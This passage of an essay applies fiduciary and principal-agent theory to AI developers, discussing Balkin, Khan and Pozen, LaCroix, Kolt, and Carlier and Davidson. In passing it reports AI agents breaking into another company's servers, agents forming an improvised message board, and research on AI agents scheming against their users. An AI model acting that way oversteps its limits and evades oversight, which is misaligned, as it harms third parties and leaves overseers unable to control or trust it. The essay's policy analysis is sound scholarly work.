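The law professor Jack Balkin has a rival account that starts with users instead of the public. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he noted that doctors and lawyers owe their clients special duties because clients have to reveal private information and can't judge what the professional does with it. Large online companies are in a similar position, so Balkin would give them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users, though less strict than a doctor's. They could still sell advertising, but they couldn't invite users' trust and then use their information against them.

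The idea suits chatbots even better than the search engines and social networks Balkin had in mind, because a company that receives users' confidences looks much more like a counsellor than a shop. Adam Raine, for example, allegedly told ChatGPT things he hid from his family.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of an ordinary company already owe loyalty to its shareholders and can't also be loyal to users the company profits from exploiting. They thought a duty weak enough to permit that business would change little. They also feared that the proposal would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning some kinds of advertising.

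Balkin replies to the first point that directors must make the company obey the law, so a legal duty to users would come before profit. This seems right, and the conflict should be milder at a public benefit corporation, whose directors can already weigh other interests. The second point is harder to answer. If a company earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot, a general duty of loyalty leaves a court to decide how far the company may go in encouraging them to keep talking. A specific rule, such as a limit on rewarding a model for long conversations, would be easier to enforce.

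Balkin's account also covers only part of the public. Hugging Face, for example, was not confiding in OpenAI when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers. In a later article, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin proposed that companies owe people who aren't users a separate duty not to become an "algorithmic nuisance" by shifting costs onto them. California's attorney general made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI for public nuisance over the break-in. This is a sensible division, in which users could claim loyalty because they have trusted the company with something, while strangers would rely on the remedies open to bystanders and on any reporting duties the law imposed on the company.

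### Who the agent is in research on AI

Most scholars who apply agency theory to AI treat the AI system as the agent, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to the company that made it. LaCroix's example of predictive policing combines a badly chosen objective, missing information and conflicting principals. A program meant to predict crime learns from arrest records, which partly measure where police already patrol. It sends more police to the same neighbourhoods, which produces more arrests there, and the residents have little chance to inspect or correct the program.

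LaCroix divides the principals into "shareholders", who are developers, users and regulators, and "stakeholders", who are the people the systems affect. A conflict between OpenAI and the public is then a dispute between principals. Neither owes the other obedience, and they have to settle it by negotiation. But he also writes that developers' privileged knowledge gives them power over affected communities, much as an agent's knowledge gives it power over a principal. He expects the problem to grow as models become more general and reach more people, because the models become harder to inspect and have to serve people who disagree more. He proposes continuing governance through audits, incident reports and public participation, and much of this would have to bind developers.

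Kolt is concerned with AI agents and the people who use them. One of his examples is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user has to worry about what the agent may do without asking, what it should report, and whether it can pass work to other agents. This is closer to the legal definition than the public's relation to OpenAI is, because the user does give instructions. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on software that acts very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. A company is slower and has money to lose, so his doubts apply less to developers. (*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the theory to groups of AI agents that might scheme against their users.)

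Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked in 2020 whether existing principal-agent models could show how dangerous advanced AI would be. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that some predictions of disaster implied agents taking far more from their principals than the literature suggested. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature provided little evidence either way. Its results depend heavily on each model's exact assumptions. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less capable of reasoning than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Hanson replied that people can make such complaints about any theory, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to show why.

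These limits affect developers unequally. Courts can still enforce judgments against OpenAI, so the assumption about contracts mostly holds, but the assumption that the principal knows what the agent could do does not. Legislators who wrote reporting rules in 2025 could hardly have listed an improvised message board for AI agents as a reportable event. A fixed list will miss such surprises, which is a reason to require developers to report anything seriously unexpected.

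Carlier and Davidson also considered a developer that knowingly takes a dangerous risk because its rivals might otherwise get ahead, even though the risk could be worthwhile for the developer and bad for humanity. They thought this belonged more naturally to public economics, which studies side effects and taxes, than to agency theory. They are probably right about the decision to take the risk, but a government that wanted to tax the risk would first have to find out about it, and would depend heavily on the developer for that information.
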